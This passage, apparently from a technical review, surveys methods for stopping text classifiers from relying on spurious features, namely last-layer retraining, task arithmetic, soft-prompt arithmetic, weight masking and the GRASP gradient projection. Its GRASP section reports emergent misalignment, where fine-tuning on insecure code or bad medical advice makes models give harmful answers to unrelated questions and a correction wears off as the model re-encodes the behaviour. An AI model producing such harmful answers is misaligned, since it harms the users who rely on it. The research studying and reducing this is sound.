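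The evidence about units comes from heat maps of selected pictures, and Le and colleagues concede that such maps may be inaccurate. After retraining, the network classified lesions in both classes more accurately with a patch than without one, and it was right on 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch. No real photographs of malignant lesions with patches existed, so the researchers had pasted patches onto photographs of malignant lesions for both retraining and testing. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, in which case the correction introduced a new artefact. Inserting stock phrases into judgments to balance a sample could cause the same problem.

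Whether the representation itself needs to change depends on how it mixes the features. Let m be the merits of a claim and s a stock phrase. If one unit holds m + s and another holds s, a new last layer can subtract the second from the first and recover m. If the only unit holds m + s, no last-layer weights can separate them. Such mixing probably explains why last-layer retraining failed on sentence pairs in *UNMASK*. Because the layers below stay frozen, the phrase remains just as recoverable from the representation as before, even when the classifier no longer uses it.

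### Subtracting what identifies the source

Task arithmetic edits the weights themselves. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it. Adding the vector to the original model gives it the new skill, and subtracting it is supposed to take a skill away. Xiruo Ding, who led the study of backdoor adjustment on social-history notes, applied this to confounding by source. Ding (2024), in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained model to predict the label and another to identify the source, then combines them:

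new weights = pretrained weights + τ(label) − λ τ(source)

Here each τ is a task vector, and λ controls how much to subtract. For example, a linear model might have two features, a word for drug use and a hospital's abbreviation, with weights that start at zero. Training on the label produces weights of 2 and 1, and training on the source produces 0 and 3. With λ = 1/3, the result is 2 and 0, which removes the abbreviation's influence as intended. With λ = 1, the result is 2 and −2, so the classifier still relies on the abbreviation, but in the opposite direction. If the word for drug use also helps to identify the source, because one hospital is a pain clinic, the subtraction reduces that word's weight too.

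The method assumes that the effects of the two weight changes add up, which is true of this linear model but only roughly true of a neural network. The developer also needs to know the source of every training text and must fine-tune twice. Ding reduces the computing resources needed by using LoRA instead of retraining all the weights. In tests with RoBERTa and Llama on clinical and general text, the subtraction could make models more robust to a change in the sources' rates. A variant for data where one source supplies most of the positive texts could also improve performance under the most extreme changes.

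Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, apply the arithmetic to a soft prompt, which is much smaller than a model's weights. The prompt consists of 100 trained vectors placed before the text, and GPT-2 itself stays unchanged. Their hybrid method first trains the prompt to predict the label. It then learns a second change to the prompt that identifies the confounder, using a linear approximation of the model's output around the trained prompt so that the effects of changes to the prompt add up. Finally, it uses a scaled version of that second change to cancel the confounder's influence.

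The table compares the hybrid with versions that use ordinary training or linearised training for both steps. Positives were five times as common in one group as in the other in the training data, and this ratio was reversed in the test data. "Low" and "high" are the two directions of the training correlation. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, on which a random ranking would score about 0.5.

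| Training of the two prompts | Social history, low | Social history, high | Death in hospital, low | Death in hospital, high | Toxic comments, low | Toxic comments, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.864 | 0.581 | 0.413 | 0.451 | 0.534 | 0.706 |
| Both linearised | 0.610 | 0.667 | 0.511 | 0.518 | 0.536 | 0.566 |
| Hybrid | 0.919 | 0.654 | 0.443 | 0.509 | 0.788 | 0.751 |

The hybrid was clearly best on toxic comments. On the social-history notes, its advantage depended on the direction of the correlation, and in the "high" direction its standard deviation over five runs was 0.200, larger than any difference between the methods. In predicting deaths in hospital, no version ranked patients much better than chance after the reversal. The fully linearised version often had the steadiest scores across different degrees of shift, but on several datasets those scores were consistently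 poor. Sheng and colleagues also point out that the theory of task arithmetic applies to two tasks with different inputs, while here both prompts are trained on the same texts.

Weight masking, a blunter method, sets the weights most involved in recognising the attribute to zero, on the assumption that they do little else. It too needs attribute labels, to find those weights. Some of the same researchers introduced a method of this type, Dual Filter, for dementia detection in 2025. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, it was among the many methods that barely differed from ordinary training.

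### Finding the spurious direction without labels

All these edits require the developer to know what to remove. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find it in the weight change that fine-tuning causes. Their method, GRASP, has three stages. It fine-tunes a language model normally with LoRA. For each adapted weight matrix, it then finds the strongest single pattern in the change, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u (the top singular vectors). Finally, it discards the fine-tuned model and starts again from the pretrained one, this time removing that pattern from every gradient g:

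g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term in angle brackets measures how much of the pattern the gradient contains. GRASP is meant only to stop fine-tuning from adding new reliance on the attribute. It isn't meant to make the attribute unrecoverable, because it leaves in place whatever the pretrained model already stored along the pattern's direction.

The strongest pattern is the spurious one only under certain assumptions. The spurious feature must push the weights in the same direction in every example, the real task must spread over many directions, and the spurious push must be much larger than the average push from the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the pattern they find and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then at least

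1 − 2T/(S√r)

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. T and S are the strengths of the task and the spurious feature, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the spurious feature is five times as strong and r is 16, the bound is 0.9. If the two are equally strong and r is 4, it is zero and guarantees nothing.

GRASP was tested on models that generate text. Fine-tuning such a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a model with 32 billion parameters, 4.0% of coherent answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning and none were after GRASP, while performance on the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

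The third test used financial advice from Reddit with a right-leaning slant. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP raised it only to 0.397. The researchers also report that GRASP produced better financial content than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77. But both scores were lower than the 1.69 the model received before any fine-tuning.

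GRASP may suit classifiers less well. In a classifier with two outcomes, a stock phrase and the merits of the claim both push the same output up or down. The strongest pattern in the weight change could easily represent the task itself, in which case GRASP would suppress what the developer wants to keep. Developers would therefore need to inspect the pattern first, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend. GRASP also requires a second complete fine-tuning on the original data, so it is closer to retraining with a safeguard than to repairing a finished model.

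### Corrections and continued training

The experiments described here correct a model once and then test it, sometimes under many different correlations. None of them follows a correction through several successive updates. Balanced greedy sampling, the sequential version of last-layer retraining, also applies its correction only after the last task.

The closest result comes from the insecure-code experiment, in which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also ran their gradient projection with a direction derived from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. After one pass through the data, 0.6% of coherent answers were misaligned. After a second pass, the rate was 3.3%, not far below the uncorrected model's 4.0%. They attribute the increase to the model learning to encode the same behaviour in other directions. With the directions that GRASP found by itself, the rate was still zero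 after three passes.

All of those passes used the same data. A court or hospital that updates its classifier every year would add new templates and abbreviations. A direction computed from the first year's weight change might not match them, and neither might a source vector or a set of erased averages. A developer would have to recompute the correction after each update and test it again, using a new attacker if the aim is to hide the attribute, or texts with the attribute inserted or deleted if the aim is to stop the classifier from using it.
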